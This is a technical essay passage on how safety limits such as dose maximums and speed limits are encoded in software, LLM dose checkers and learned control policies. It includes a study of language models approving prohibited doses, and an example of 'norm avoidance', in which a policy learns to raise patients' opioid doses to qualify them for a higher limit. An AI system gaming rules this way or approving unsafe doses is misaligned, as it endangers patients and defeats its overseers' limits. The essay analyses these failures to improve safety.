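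Manufacturers can later change the limits with less evidence. In December 2025 the FDA (2025) cleared a version of the Omnipod 5 algorithm whose lowest glucose target was 100 mg/dl instead of 110. A lower target generally means more insulin and less margin before blood glucose falls too low. The manufacturer supported the change with a simulated trial, which compared virtual patients at the new target with real-world results at the old one. The new version also let users acknowledge a particular alert and stay in automated mode. Users may well want this, but earlier experience with infusion pumps suggests monitoring such changes closely.

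### Guidelines as code

Prescribing software applies its limits earlier, when the doctor enters the order. Many of these limits come from guidelines written as prose, and informaticians have been trying for decades to publish guidelines that hospital computers can run directly. Arden Syntax, a standard language for medical rules since 1992, lets an expert write the logic once and share it. Each hospital still has to write the code that fetches its own data, because hospitals may store the same kidney result under different names or in different units. That code goes inside curly braces, so people in the field call this the curly braces problem. A newer standard, Clinical Quality Language, works with a common format for health records, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

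Missing data causes more subtle errors. Take this rule for an invented drug:

if clearance < 30 then maximum = 50 mg, otherwise maximum = 100 mg

If nobody has tested the patient's kidneys, Clinical Quality Language evaluates "clearance < 30" as null, meaning unknown. But its if-then-else treats null like false, so the untested patient gets the higher limit of 100 mg unless the rule's author adds a separate branch that asks for a test. It may also be unclear whether a patient's only result still counts if it is two years old, because a guideline to "check kidney function" may not specify how recent the check must be.

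Limits that cover several drugs also need a conversion table. American opioid guidance expresses each drug as an equivalent amount of morphine, with a factor of 1.5 for oral oxycodone. A patient taking 60 mg of oxycodone a day therefore counts as taking 90 mg of morphine. If two hospitals used different factors, the same prescription could set off a warning at only one of them.

### Language models as dose checkers

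A language model can read a question in ordinary words, so nobody has to fill in every field first. Kousar and colleagues tested how well eight models apply dose limits to such questions. They collected 230 questions about paracetamol and ibuprofen, mostly from Reddit, and classified each using American product labels. The proposed dose was permitted in 74 cases and prohibited in 114. The other 42 lacked necessary information or required clinical judgement.

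The models' accuracy ranged from 44.8% to 62.2%, while always answering "no" would have scored 49.6%. For a safety check, overall accuracy matters less than how often a model approves a prohibited dose, and that rate varied much more, from 14.0% to 60.5%. Two models with nearly the same accuracy, 53.0% and 54.3%, approved 14.0% and 48.2% of prohibited doses.

The researchers then changed the instructions. One version added a checklist of things to consider, such as earlier doses and missing information, and another supplied the facts from the product labels. The trade-offs are clearest in the results for GPT-5.4-mini.

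| Instructions | Accuracy | Prohibited doses approved | Unanswerable questions recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 62.2% | 22.8% | 69.0% |
| With checklist | 30.9% | 0.0% | 95.2% |
| With label facts | 65.7% | 28.9% | 33.3% |
| With both | 60.4% | 14.9% | 71.4% |

With the checklist, the model never approved a prohibited dose, but it withheld approval so often that always answering "yes" would have been more accurate. With the label facts, it was more accurate overall but much worse at identifying cases with missing information. Supplying the facts raised accuracy in all eight models but made six of them worse at identifying these cases. This may be because a model given an exact limit is more likely to give a definite answer, even when the time of the person's last dose is missing.

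Some of the disagreement may be over which limit to use. A model that applied the general maximum of 4,000 mg a day to Extra Strength Tylenol would allow a fourth dose of 1,000 mg, which the benchmark counts as a violation. Five of the eight were also fairly small open-weight models from 2024, and models stronger than all eight have since appeared.

*Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* (2025) also tested a model on hospital pharmacists' task of catching prescribing errors, using 40 invented cases that contained 91 errors. A pharmacist working with the model did better than either alone, with an accuracy of 61%, and was 1.5 times as accurate as a pharmacist alone at detecting errors that could cause serious harm. This supports using a model as a second reader, but an accuracy of 61% is too low to replace other checks.

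Kousar and colleagues also tried a conventional program, which searched each question for the drug, dose and time and then applied the label's limits. It could process only 38 of the 230 questions and got 13 of those right, largely because people describe their doses in too many different ways for simple text patterns to match. A pump avoids this problem by making the nurse enter each fact in its own field. A combined system could use a language model to fill in the fields, ask the user about any that are empty, and check the limits with ordinary code. Its weakness is that the model might fill in a made-up time for the last dose instead of leaving the field blank, and the code would then apply the correct limit to the wrong information.

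## Making a learned system respect an encoded limit

The limits in an insulin controller are conventional code, so the controller stays within them unless the code has a bug. A learned policy contains no such code, so its developer has to build the limit into training, add a run-time filter, or do both.

### Training with a budget

Developers usually build a limit into training with a constrained Markov decision process. In an ordinary Markov decision process, a system takes one action at a time. Each action earns a reward and leads to a new state, such as a new position and speed, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. The constrained version also gives each action a cost and sets a budget for the total:

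maximise E[reward] subject to E[cost] ≤ d

E is the expected value, meaning the average over many trips, and d is the budget. For a car in a 30 km/h zone, the cost of a trip could be the average amount by which the car exceeds the limit, so a trip at a constant 32 km/h has a cost of 2.

Most training methods can only maximise a single number, so developers subtract the cost from the reward:

score = reward − λ × (cost − d)

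The multiplier λ (lambda) is the price of one unit of cost. With a simple penalty, the designer has to guess this price. Here the training finds it by alternating between two steps. It improves the policy at the current price, then adjusts the price:

new λ = old λ + η × (average cost − d), or zero if the result is negative

The number η (eta) sets how quickly the price changes. In *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026), for example, the price rises when the policy exceeds its budget and otherwise falls. An invented training run with a budget of 0.2 km/h and η = 0.5 might begin like this:

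| Round | Average excess (km/h) | Old λ | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 0 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 0 | 2.3 | 2.2 |

By round 3 the car never speeds, so the penalty multiplier starts to fall, and if it falls far enough, speeding will become worthwhile again. *Constrained Flow Policy Updates* (2026) explains that the constrained quantity swings above and below its limit because the multiplier adds up past violations. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a common remedy, which is to make the multiplier also respond to the size of the current violation and how fast it is changing.

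The method can work well when an average is what matters. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a simulated factory with a carbon budget of 31.35 units. Without the constraint, the learned policy earned 257.8 and emitted 99.08 units. With it, the policy earned 178.4 and emitted 28.44. The multiplier rose from zero to about 1.40, near the theoretically correct price of 1.20. The harm from carbon doesn't depend on which day the factory emits it, but the danger to a pedestrian depends greatly on whether a car's excess speed comes all at once.

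### Why an average budget is not a speed limit

Two invented policies for the 30 km/h zone have the same average cost.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Trips on which the car speeds | 1% | 100% |
| Excess on those trips | 20 km/h | 0.2 km/h |
| Average excess over all trips | 0.2 km/h | 0.2 km/h |
| Average excess on the worst 10% of trips | 2 km/h | 0.2 km/h |

Policy A drives through the zone at 50 km/h on one trip in a hundred. Policy B's excess speed is within the error of most speedometers. The multiplier depends only on the average excess speed, which is the same for both policies, so it changes by the same amount for each. Both policies comply with a budget of 0.2 km/h.

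Stronger-sounding guarantees can have the same gap. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, with high probability, every policy its method runs during training keeps its expected cost within budget, but an individual run can still exceed that budget.

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, ran trained policies for 100 episodes each and compared the average cost of all episodes with the average of the ten worst. The cost budget was 25. In the navigation tasks, cost rose whenever a simulated robot touched a hazard or broke another safety condition. In the speed tasks, cost was the number of steps, out of at most 1,000, on which a robot exceeded its speed threshold.

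| Task | Training method | Average cost | Worst 10% of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal among hazards | CPO | 19 | 139 |
| Push a box among hazards | SAC-Lagrangian | 8 | 76 |
| Four-legged robot with a speed threshold | SAC-Lagrangian | 2.9 | 6.1 |
| Running robot with a speed threshold | SAC-Lagrangian | 308 | 597 |
| Running robot with a speed threshold | OQ-SAC | 0 | 0 |

SAC-Lagrangian and CPO both limit average cost, the former by using a multiplier. OQ-SAC, Tetteh and Fleming's own method, penalises the worst predicted outcomes. The policies in the first two rows met the budget on average but exceeded it several times over in their worst episodes. Across the three navigation tasks in which Tetteh and Fleming first compared the standard methods, the cost in the worst tenth of episodes was 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget. On two of these tasks, tightening the constraint mostly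 made the robots stop doing the task and did not bring the worst episodes within budget.

Results were better on the speed tasks. OQ-SAC kept the worst tenth within budget in every training run on three of the four robots, and other methods also succeeded on some of them. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that a policy can avoid bad episodes when it can reliably be both safe and successful, which a robot can do if it only has to run more slowly. This is encouraging for speed limits, because a car can nearly always slow down. But all the successes were on speed tasks and all the failures on navigation tasks, so some other difference between the two groups could be the cause. A robot also counts as safe here if it exceeds its threshold on up to 2.5% of steps, and going just over the threshold counts the same as going twice as fast.

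A budget of zero would close the gap in principle. The amount of speeding on a trip can't be negative, so it can average zero only if practically every trip has none. But with a zero budget, the penalty weight can never fall, because no policy can come in under budget. It keeps rising as long as there is any speeding, and the policy may become so cautious that it hardly moves. Testing also can't confirm that the average is exactly zero, since a policy that speeds on one trip in a thousand is quite likely to complete a hundred trips without speeding.

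Another approach gives each state its own multiplier, so the penalty for speeding could be higher outside a school than on an empty main road. A neural network usually has to estimate these multipliers, and *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the network can wrongly penalise safe states close to dangerous ones. A car might then crawl along the 50 km/h road just before the zone.

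Some limits are budgets that apply to each person rather than on average. The daily maximum for paracetamol is one, because a patient's remaining allowance doesn't depend on what other patients have taken. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) adds the remaining budget to the state and calculates in advance whether it is enough to finish safely, so the system can rule out unsafe actions before the policy chooses. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly converts the remaining budget into a threshold for the next action. Both methods check the policy's actions instead of shaping the policy itself.

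### Run-time filters

A run-time filter checks every action, so compliance on ninety-nine trips can't offset a violation on another. Inside the 30 km/h zone, the simplest kind of filter is enough: it replaces a request for 41 km/h with 30. As the car approaches the zone, the filter has to start slowing it while its speed is still legal, so that it enters at no more than 30 km/h.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues showed how to build filters, which they call shields, from a temporal-logic formula. The method treats driving as a game in which the car moves and then the environment responds in the worst way the model allows.

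1. A program converts the formula into an automaton that flags any violation.
2. The engineer writes a simplified model of what the environment can do.
3. The program combines the two and finds the set W of states from which the system can keep obeying the formula for ever, whatever the environment does.
4. At run time, the filter permits an action only if every state it could lead to is in W.

In one example, a water tank holds 100 litres, up to 2 litres flow in each second while the valve is open, and the valve must stay open for at least three seconds. The filter therefore blocks any action that would open the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. The tank would not overflow immediately, but it might do so before the valve could close.

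For the 30 km/h zone, suppose the filter may count on the same gentle braking as Maierhofer and colleagues' speed rule, 2 metres per second squared. The car is in W if it can still reach 30 km/h (8.3 metres per second) by the sign:

v² ≤ 8.3² + 2 × 2 × distance to the sign

| Distance to the sign | Highest permitted speed |
|---|---|
| 31 m | 50 km/h |
| 20 m | 44 km/h |
| 10 m | 38 km/h |
| 5 m | 34 km/h |
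| 0 m | 30 km/h |

At 50 km/h and 31 metres from the sign, the only permitted action is to brake at 2 m/s². But if the filter checks the car's speed only twice a second, the car can travel another 7 metres before the next check, so braking has to start about 38 metres away.

The software therefore needs the limit well before the car reaches the sign, either from a map or from a camera that can read the sign at that distance. If a parked van hides the sign until the car is 20 metres away, the car has to brake at 3.1 metres per second squared to comply. If the van hides it until 10 metres, the car has to brake at 6.2 metres per second squared, close to an emergency stop. If the software receives the limit only at the sign, the car is already violating the formula and the filter has no permitted action left.

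Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the filter prevents every violation, provided that the environment behaves only in ways the model allows. They also prove that it interferes as little as possible, because it blocks an action only if, under the model, the action could lead to a violation. Both proofs depend on the model. If ice limits braking to 1 metre per second squared, a car that starts braking 31 metres away will pass the sign at 41 km/h. An engineer can prevent this by assuming ice everywhere, but the car will then start slowing 62 metres before every sign, even when the road is dry.

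Building a filter also takes a lot of computing, since step 3 may have to consider every combination of positions and speeds. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2020), in *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems*, describe a filter that works out during operation which states the system could soon reach, and analyses only those. They tested it on a two-player version of the computer game Snake. A city street has far more possible states than Snake, although a filter for speed alone can ignore most of them.

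### Control barrier functions

The filter above lets a car drive at 50 km/h until the last possible moment and then makes it brake. A control barrier function produces a smoother response by limiting how quickly a system may use up its safety margin.

Let h be the margin below the speed limit, so h = v_max − v. The car obeys the limit as long as h is not negative. The barrier condition is

rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

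where α (alpha) is a positive number that the engineer chooses. The margin may shrink quickly when it is large, but only slowly when it is small, and not at all when it reaches zero. Since accelerating reduces the margin at exactly the rate of acceleration a, the condition becomes

a ≤ α × (v_max − v)

With a limit of 30 km/h and α = 0.5 per second, the bound is:

| Speed | Highest permitted acceleration |
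|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 1.4 m/s² |
| 25 km/h | 0.7 m/s² |
| 29 km/h | 0.1 m/s² |
| 30 km/h | 0 |
| 33 km/h | −0.4 m/s², so the car must brake |

The car uses the policy's output or the bound, whichever is lower. When a system controls several things at once, such as steering and braking, a small optimisation finds the permitted action closest to the policy's output. The last row shows that a car already over the limit has to slow back down towards it.

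A barrier can also cover the approach to the zone. Using the earlier braking formula, let

h = 8.3² + 2 × 2 × distance − v²

The same condition then gives a ≤ α × h ÷ (2v) − 2. For a car still doing 50 km/h, this permits an acceleration of 3 m/s² at 100 metres from the sign and almost none at 60 metres. It requires braking at 0.6 by 50 metres, 1.3 by 40 metres and the maximum of 2 by 31 metres. Passengers would probably prefer this to the sudden braking that the simpler filter causes.

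The guarantee assumes that the equations describe the car correctly and that the brakes are strong enough to meet the bound. It also assumes continuous control. A computer that updates ten times a second needs an α of at most 10, or a single step could take the car past the limit. The simple version doesn't work for insulin, which acts with a delay, so h has to include insulin on board as well as current glucose.

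Ames, Grizzle and Tabuada applied barrier functions to adaptive cruise control in 2014, and later researchers extended the idea to lane keeping. According to Mehdipour and colleagues, by 2023 nobody had found a way to generate a barrier automatically for any given traffic situation. The short formula above is enough for a speed limit, but there is no comparably simple one for a junction with cyclists, a bus and a car reversing out of a drive.

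### When two limits conflict

Sometimes no action satisfies every constraint, as when a patient is still in shock at the maximum dose of a vasopressor. Training with separate multipliers for blood pressure and dose would keep raising both multipliers without ever finding a policy that meets both constraints, and a strict filter would block every action.

Rulebooks, which Censi and colleagues introduced for self-driving cars in 2019, handle conflicts between rules by ranking the rules. In an example from Mehdipour and colleagues, keeping clear of pedestrians ranks above staying in lane, which ranks above the speed limit. The car scores each possible path by how badly it breaks each rule, then compares the paths on the highest rule first and moves down only to settle ties. Some rules may share a rank.

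Suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h first detects a 30 km/h sign 10 metres ahead, and the lorry close behind can avoid hitting the car if it brakes at up to 4 m/s². The car's rules, in order of priority, are to avoid a collision, obey the speed limit and brake no harder than 2 m/s².

| Braking (m/s²) | Collision with the lorry | Excess at the sign | Braking beyond 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | 20 km/h | 0 |
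| 2 | No | 15 km/h | 0 |
| 4 | No | 8 km/h | 2 |
| 6.2 | Yes | 0 | 4.2 |

The collision rule eliminates the last option, even though only that option obeys the speed limit. The speed rule then selects braking at 4, although it is uncomfortable. If the system instead minimised a weighted sum of violations, it could choose to hit the lorry to avoid a large enough excess speed.

Rulebooks also give a fair way to judge a car afterwards, since a car that broke the speed limit may have had no better option. Mehdipour and colleagues describe a method by Xiao and colleagues in which a path fails if the car could have taken another path that broke only lower-priority rules. Braking at 6.2 fails this test because the car could have avoided the lorry by speeding slightly.

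If rules are strictly ranked and the top one scores the probability of a collision, any reduction in that probability, however small, outweighs everything below it, and the car will hardly move. Designers therefore have to decide how small a risk to treat as zero, which brings back some of the trade-offs the ranking was supposed to avoid.

### Choosing between the methods

| Method | What it guarantees | What it assumes | How it fails |
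|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained training | Average cost within budget, if training succeeds | Real use resembles the simulator or training data | Rare, large violations |
| Run-time filter | The formula holds at every step | A model covering everything the environment might do | The model is wrong, or no permitted action remains |
| Barrier function | The margin never becomes negative | Accurate equations, and brakes or pumps that can respond | Delays, weak brakes or situations with no known barrier |
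| Rulebook | The best available option under the ranking | Good predictions of what each option will violate | A bad ranking, or a better option that the planner never considered |

For a posted speed limit, a filter or a barrier is the better choice, because the physics is simple and the limit applies to every trip. Constrained training is still useful with a filter, since a policy whose actions would seldom break the limit needs less correction and drives more smoothly. A rulebook doesn't guarantee any limit except perhaps the highest-ranked one, but a car in real traffic needs some way to choose which rules to follow when it can't obey them all.

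### Planning under rules that can change

*Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) compared removing illegal actions with penalising them. A simulated robot arm had to push a cube across a grid of nine cells without entering the centre cell, unless a coloured sign permitted it. The arm planned by predicting the result of each push from camera images. One version ignored the law, one added a penalty for each predicted violation, and one removed any push it predicted would be illegal.

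| Treatment of illegal pushes | Reached the goal | Kept out of the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 99.8% | 11.3% |
| Penalised | 95.8% | 44.8% |
| Deleted | 66.2% | 65.5% |

Deleting illegal pushes produced the most compliance, but the arm still broke the rule in about a third of runs because its predictions were often wrong. Compliance with the full set of rules rose from 64.7% to 93% when the researchers gave the planner perfect information about the cube's position, and to 88.7% when they added a 4 cm safety margin around the cube. Both results show how much a filter depends on its model of the world. The other versions completed the task more often, but partly by taking an illegal shortcut.

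The researchers then added a law partway through each run that required the arm to return the cube to its starting cell. In 152 of 400 runs the cube was in the centre at that moment, in most cases legally, because the sign had permitted it until the change. The rules required a cube in the centre to leave it, a fallback duty that applies once someone has broken the main one. By the next step, 114 of the 152 cubes were back in a legal cell.

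A similar problem arises when a variable speed limit drops from 50 to 30 while a car is on that stretch of road. The formula "always at most 30" is false from that instant and does not specify what the car should do next. An encoding for a changing limit therefore needs its own fallback duty, such as slowing at 2 metres per second squared until the car reaches 30.

Checking the law took 16.6 milliseconds per decision, which is fast enough for a car. But the planner took 12.5 seconds per push, long enough for a car at 50 km/h to travel about 174 metres.

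Legal constraints can also be imposed during training. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Makarova and Abbas, 2025) takes its constraint from deontic logic, the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. The algorithm starts with a policy that has at least a 0.85 probability of meeting the constraint, such as reaching a goal without entering a hazard. It then goes through the states one by one, discarding any action that would lower the probability too far and switching to the remaining action with the highest reward.

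Makarova and Abbas prove that every intermediate policy meets the constraint, and that the algorithm stops when no single change would improve the reward. But a better policy may require two changes at once, and in a test world with only six states, the algorithm stopped at a worse one. Trying some actions at random helped, but even at the best setting the algorithm found the best policy in only 42 of 100 runs for the hazard constraint. A probability threshold of 0.85 permits a violation in 15% of runs, so a speed or dose limit would need one much closer to 1.

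A policy may also learn to escape a rule without breaking it. Alcaraz (2026) calls this norm avoidance in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*. Suppose a hospital sets a higher opioid limit for patients who have developed tolerance, and defines tolerance by the dose they have taken over the past week. A policy rewarded for pain relief could learn to raise every patient's dose just enough to qualify them for the higher limit, and a run-time filter would permit each of those doses.

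### Should the filter be on during training?

If the filter will be on when the system is in use, it seems natural to train with it on. This also prevents dangerous exploration, which matters if any training takes place on real roads or with real patients, but it can interfere with learning.

Liu (2026), in *Auditability Is Not One Property*, trained eight policies to balance a pole on a moving cart, with and without a hard mask. In some states, the mask left only one action. With the mask, the average score fell from 327.0 to 271.6, but three policies improved while five got worse.

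Part of the cause is arithmetic. The training method adjusts the policy in proportion to

gradient of log π(a | s) × reward

where π(a | s) is the probability of choosing action a in state s. When only one action remains, its probability is 1 whatever the parameters are. The logarithm is then always zero, so the gradient is zero too and the policy learns nothing from that step. The mask did this on between 37% and 74% of training steps.

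The result may not carry over to speed limits. Liu's mask was based on the policy's own earlier behaviour, and it forced the policy to repeat that behaviour, which produced more evidence for the mask. A speed limit is set by law and doesn't depend on what the policy does. A speed filter also lets the car choose any speed up to 30, so the policy can still learn which is best. The problem is more likely at 31 metres from the sign, where braking at 2 is the only permitted action.

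One way to avoid this problem is to train without the mask, so that the policy can learn from its violations, and turn the mask on when the system is put to use. *Lagrangian or Lyapunov?* (2026) takes this approach to energy budgets for mobile phone base stations. This works in a simulator, where violations harm nobody.

Alshiekh and colleagues consider two ways to train with a filter that replaces unsafe actions. If the policy selects 41 km/h and the filter sends 30 instead, training can penalise the choice of 41, which teaches the policy to stop selecting it. Training can also credit that choice with the reward the car earned at 30. The policy may then keep selecting 41, because training never exposes it to the consequences of driving at that speed. In either case, the filter has to stay on after training. In Liu's study, policies trained with masks scored lower when the masks were removed,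 averaging 225.1. Nobody has shown that the trained policy would obey the limit if a developer sold it without its filter.

### Learned dosing policies

Making a learned system respect a limit is harder in dosing, because a hospital can't let the system try doses freely on patients. Researchers instead use offline reinforcement learning, which trains the system on records of what doctors did and what happened to the patients.

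The best-known example concerns sepsis, in which the body's response to infection damages its own organs. In 2018, Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues published *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician* in *Nature Medicine*. They trained a policy on intensive care records to choose doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors. They reported that the policy's choices had a higher estimated value than the doctors' choices, and that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched its recommendations.

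Later work often keeps a similar set-up. In *Exploring a Graph-based Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025), the policy receives a summary of each patient's condition every four hours and chooses one of 25 combinations, with five levels of each treatment. The reward is +1 if the patient survives and −1 if not. It includes no maximum dose, so a policy can learn to exceed one if the records suggest that high doses help.

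In 2019, Russell Jeter and colleagues examined the treatments that the 2018 policy recommended for individual patients and questioned whether it had learned the best strategy. Confounding is a general difficulty. Doctors give the most vasopressor to the sickest patients, who are also the most likely to die. Unless the records capture everything that made those patients sicker, a policy may wrongly learn that the drug is dangerous and recommend too little of it.

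Testing a policy on old records is also difficult. The most direct method uses only patients whose doctors did what the policy would have done. With one decision every four hours, a patient has 18 decisions over 72 hours. If doctors agreed with the policy 80% of the time, independently at each step, they would agree on all 18 for only 0.8¹⁸, or 1.8%, of patients. *medR* (2026), a more recent sepsis study, has 7,501 patients, so about 135 would remain. At 50% agreement, probably none would. Other statistical methods make better use of partial matches but need further assumptions.

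Some newer studies add explicit safety constraints. *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (2025) used 18,923 intensive care stays to train a sepsis policy with two safeguards. Constraints keep vital signs within acceptable ranges, and a "guardian" stops the policy from recommending treatments unlike those in the data. The guardian is useful because a policy trained offline can easily overestimate the benefit of a dose that doctors almost never gave. But the system applies its constraints using CPO, which limits violations only on average. Constraining vital signs also does not cap the dose, and a patient's blood pressure can be normal while the drug maintaining it damages the circulation in their fingers.

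Other researchers measure how closely a policy's decisions match those of clinicians. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) reports how far a policy's doses differ from the clinicians' and how often the two agree on extreme choices, such as giving no treatment. A small difference is reassuring, but a policy that copied the clinicians' mistakes would also differ little from them.

Dividing doses into five bins, as *medR* also does for each treatment, creates a further problem for encoding a maximum. Suppose the top bin for a vasopressor covers everything above 0.4 micrograms per kilogram per minute, while the hospital's hard limit is 0.8. Doses of 0.5 and 2.0 are then the same action, so no constraint on the policy's choice of bin can permit one and forbid the other. Someone has to convert the bin into an exact dose before a pump can deliver it, and the limit has to apply to that dose.

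*Deep learning guided propofol ketamine dosing and inflammation trajectories in elderly burns* reports that a learned policy for dosing two anaesthetic drugs never violated its hard safety limits. This suggests the constraint worked, but it is little evidence of whether the doses were right, and the researchers call for a randomised trial with clinicians involved. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics*, a review, similarly recommends testing such systems prospectively and using them to support rather than replace doctors' decisions.

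Researchers are also developing learned policies that would run on the pump itself. In *Transport physics-informed reinforcement learning agents deployed in standalone infusion pumps*, the policy trains partly on a permanent store of examples from a conventional model of how drugs travel through a catheter. Good examples make bad doses less likely but cannot block them, whereas a hard limit in ordinary code can block a bad dose without a model of the patient.

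The hard limit still changes the treatment. If the policy selects 1.1 micrograms per kilogram per minute and the pump delivers 0.8, the patient gets a dose that the policy rejected in favour of a higher one. The policy's next choice may also be wrong if it is based on the patient having received 1.1. The pump therefore has to report the delivered dose to the policy and alert a doctor if it repeatedly has to reduce the selected dose.

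## Applying the right limit to the wrong facts

Even a correct formula fails when one of its inputs is false. The software may have the wrong limit, as when a map lists a 30 km/h street at 50, or the wrong facts about the situation, such as an incorrect weight for a patient. Engineers use the term "grounding" for establishing such facts from sensors, maps or records, so both errors are grounding failures.

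These failures are hard to find from the system's own records. The rule for the zone was G(in zone ⇒ v ≤ 30), and if the software wrongly evaluates "in zone" as false, the formula holds at any speed. For a car doing 44 km/h, software that has the limit as 50 calculates a margin of 6 km/h, when the true margin is −14. The log then shows no violation, so finding it requires an independent record of the true limit, such as notes and video from somebody sitting in the car.

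### Three days in Brussels

The Belgian group johanna.be made such a record in July 2026. It campaigns for pedestrian and cyclist safety, so it was not neutral, but it published video clips that others can check. Its testers drove a Tesla Model 3 for about 400 km over three days in Brussels and three nearby places, according to *Autonomes Fahren*, a report by the Belgian broadcaster BRF. They kept mostly to low-speed streets where people walk and cycle, so the results don't show how the system drives in general.

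The car broke the limit on 16 of the 29 sections of 30 km/h street. The group's summary gives 44 km/h as the average speed on those sections, but Carscoops' *Belgian Test Finds Tesla FSD Speeding And Trying To Pass Cyclists Illegally* (2026) explains that this is the average of the highest speed on each section. A car that briefly reached 44 km/h would therefore count the same as one that held that speed for the whole section. Peak speed still matters to anyone crossing at that moment, and the group cites World Health Organization figures that a pedestrian hit at 44 km/h is almost six times as likely to die as one hit at 30 km/h.

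The car also exceeded the 20 km/h limit in five of twelve residential zones. It repeatedly tried to overtake cyclists on cycle streets, where Belgian law forbids this, and the supervising driver stopped several attempts. But the group found that the system drove cautiously and courteously around pedestrians and cyclists, often giving way before it had to.

This was one car running one version of the software. Even if the 29 sections had been a random sample, 16 violations would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 38% to 72%. The display error was more consistent, with the screen showing too high a limit on roughly 90% of the sections. It often showed the 30 sign briefly before going back to 50.

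### Where the 30 went

The average peak of 44 km/h is below 50, as expected if the car was obeying the limit on its screen. Tesla also designed the system to sometimes exceed limits on purpose. In *Article 39*, a page on its request for exemptions from European rules, Tesla asks that the system be allowed to adapt its speed to surrounding traffic, "even when this exceeds the detected speed limit". Traficom, the Finnish transport agency, notes that this contextual speed setting departs from current legislation. But the testers had switched that setting off and set the speed offset to zero, so a wrong limit is a more likely explanation than deliberate speeding.

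It can't be the whole explanation. If the 90% refers to the same 29 sections, the limit was wrong on about 26 of them, but the car exceeded 30 on only 16. Traffic probably slowed the car on some of the rest, since the group recorded higher speeds where traffic flowed freely.

The camera worked whenever the 30 appeared on the screen, so in those cases the fault lies somewhere after it. There are at least three possible causes, which a tester could tell apart.

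| Possible fault | Link | What a tester would find |
|---|---|---|
| The map still lists the street at 50, and the software prefers the map to the camera | Map | The display is right on streets where the map is up to date |
| The software treats a zone sign like an ordinary speed sign | Formula | The display goes back to 50 at the first junction |
| The learned policy pays little attention to the limit | Policy | The car exceeds 30 even while the screen shows 30 |

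An outdated map is plausible because Brussels made 30 km/h its default only in 2021, as Lambert (2026), in *Tesla 'FSD' sped in 55% of Brussels 30 km/h zones*, mentions. Confusing the signs would also be an easy mistake. In Belgium an ordinary speed sign applies up to the next junction, whereas a zone sign applies until another sign ends the zone. The usual limit in Belgian towns outside Brussels is 50, so software that let the 30 lapse at a junction would naturally fall back to 50. The correct encoding needs a temporal operator that refers to the past:

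in zone = (no end-of-zone sign) since (zone sign)

This is true if the car has passed a zone sign and has not since passed an end-of-zone sign. But a car that misses the end-of-zone sign will stay at 30 until some other source corrects it.

Tesla has not said which explanation is right, and it did not respond to Reuters, whose report Claims Journal published as *Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds* (2026). Earlier that month, Tesla had released a study in which it claimed that cars using the system do not speed excessively and match the traffic around them. Tesla's claim and the safety group's finding could both be true, since other drivers may be speeding too.

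### What the regulators answered

The group sent its report on 7 September to RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority that had approved the system in April, and to the Flemish ministry that had authorised it in Belgium. It asked both to reconsider before a vote on EU-wide approval, which was then planned for 6 October.

RDW replied that it would consider the report as part of its monitoring, and that conclusions about a vehicle system require a thorough evaluation of all the information. *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, which RDW wrote before the Belgian report, describes more than 1,000 test runs by RDW and a comparison with recent Teslas that lacked the system. In November, RDW approved a cut from 50% to 10% in the margin by which the system may exceed limits, according to Afonso (2026) in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*. If the software calculates the smaller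 margin from a wrongly detected limit of 50 km/h, it can still allow 55 km/h in a 30 km/h zone.

The Flemish ministry's spokesperson called the product a learning system that adapts over time, and said that the driver remains fully responsible. BRF adds that the Flemish minister had obtained figures from Tesla putting the accident risk off the motorway at almost ten times lower than in conventional driving. Those figures don't measure compliance with speed limits, and a system can crash less often overall and still drive too fast past a row of houses. Even in a learning system, more driving data will not correct a wrong map entry or junction rule unless somebody notices the error, which is harder when cars log their own speeding as lawful.

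### Accuracy by the kilometre

Since July 2024 every new car sold in the European Union has had to include intelligent speed assistance, which warns drivers when they exceed the limit or slows the car. The system gets the limit from a camera, a map or both. Common camera errors include reading a sign meant for a slip road, reading a speed sticker on the back of a lorry, and missing the small plate that restricts a limit to wet weather.

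The EU's technical rules, Delegated Regulation 2021/1958, require the system to have the correct limit for at least 90% of the distance in a test drive, with a lower minimum for each type of road. Scoring by distance gives little weight to short streets. Suppose a test drive covers 400 km, of which 150 km is urban and 25 km is in 30 km/h zones. A system that has the wrong limit in all of those zones and the right limit everywhere else is correct for 94% of the whole drive and 83% of the urban part. It would score zero if the test measured the share of 30 km/h zones in which it had the right limit.

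That may be tolerable in a system that only warns the driver, but much less so in one that controls the speed.

### When a school zone is active

Many school zones have a lower limit for only part of the day, so the software has to determine where the limit applies and whether it applies now. In the United States, whether it applies at a given time depends on the wording of the sign.

| Condition on the sign | What the software has to establish | How it can go wrong |
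|---|---|---|
| When flashing | Whether the warning light is operating | A broken light looks the same as one that is switched off |
| Posted hours on school days | The local time and that school's calendar | A holiday, a snow day or a summer session |
| When children are present | Whether there are any children, and who counts as one | A parked van hides them |

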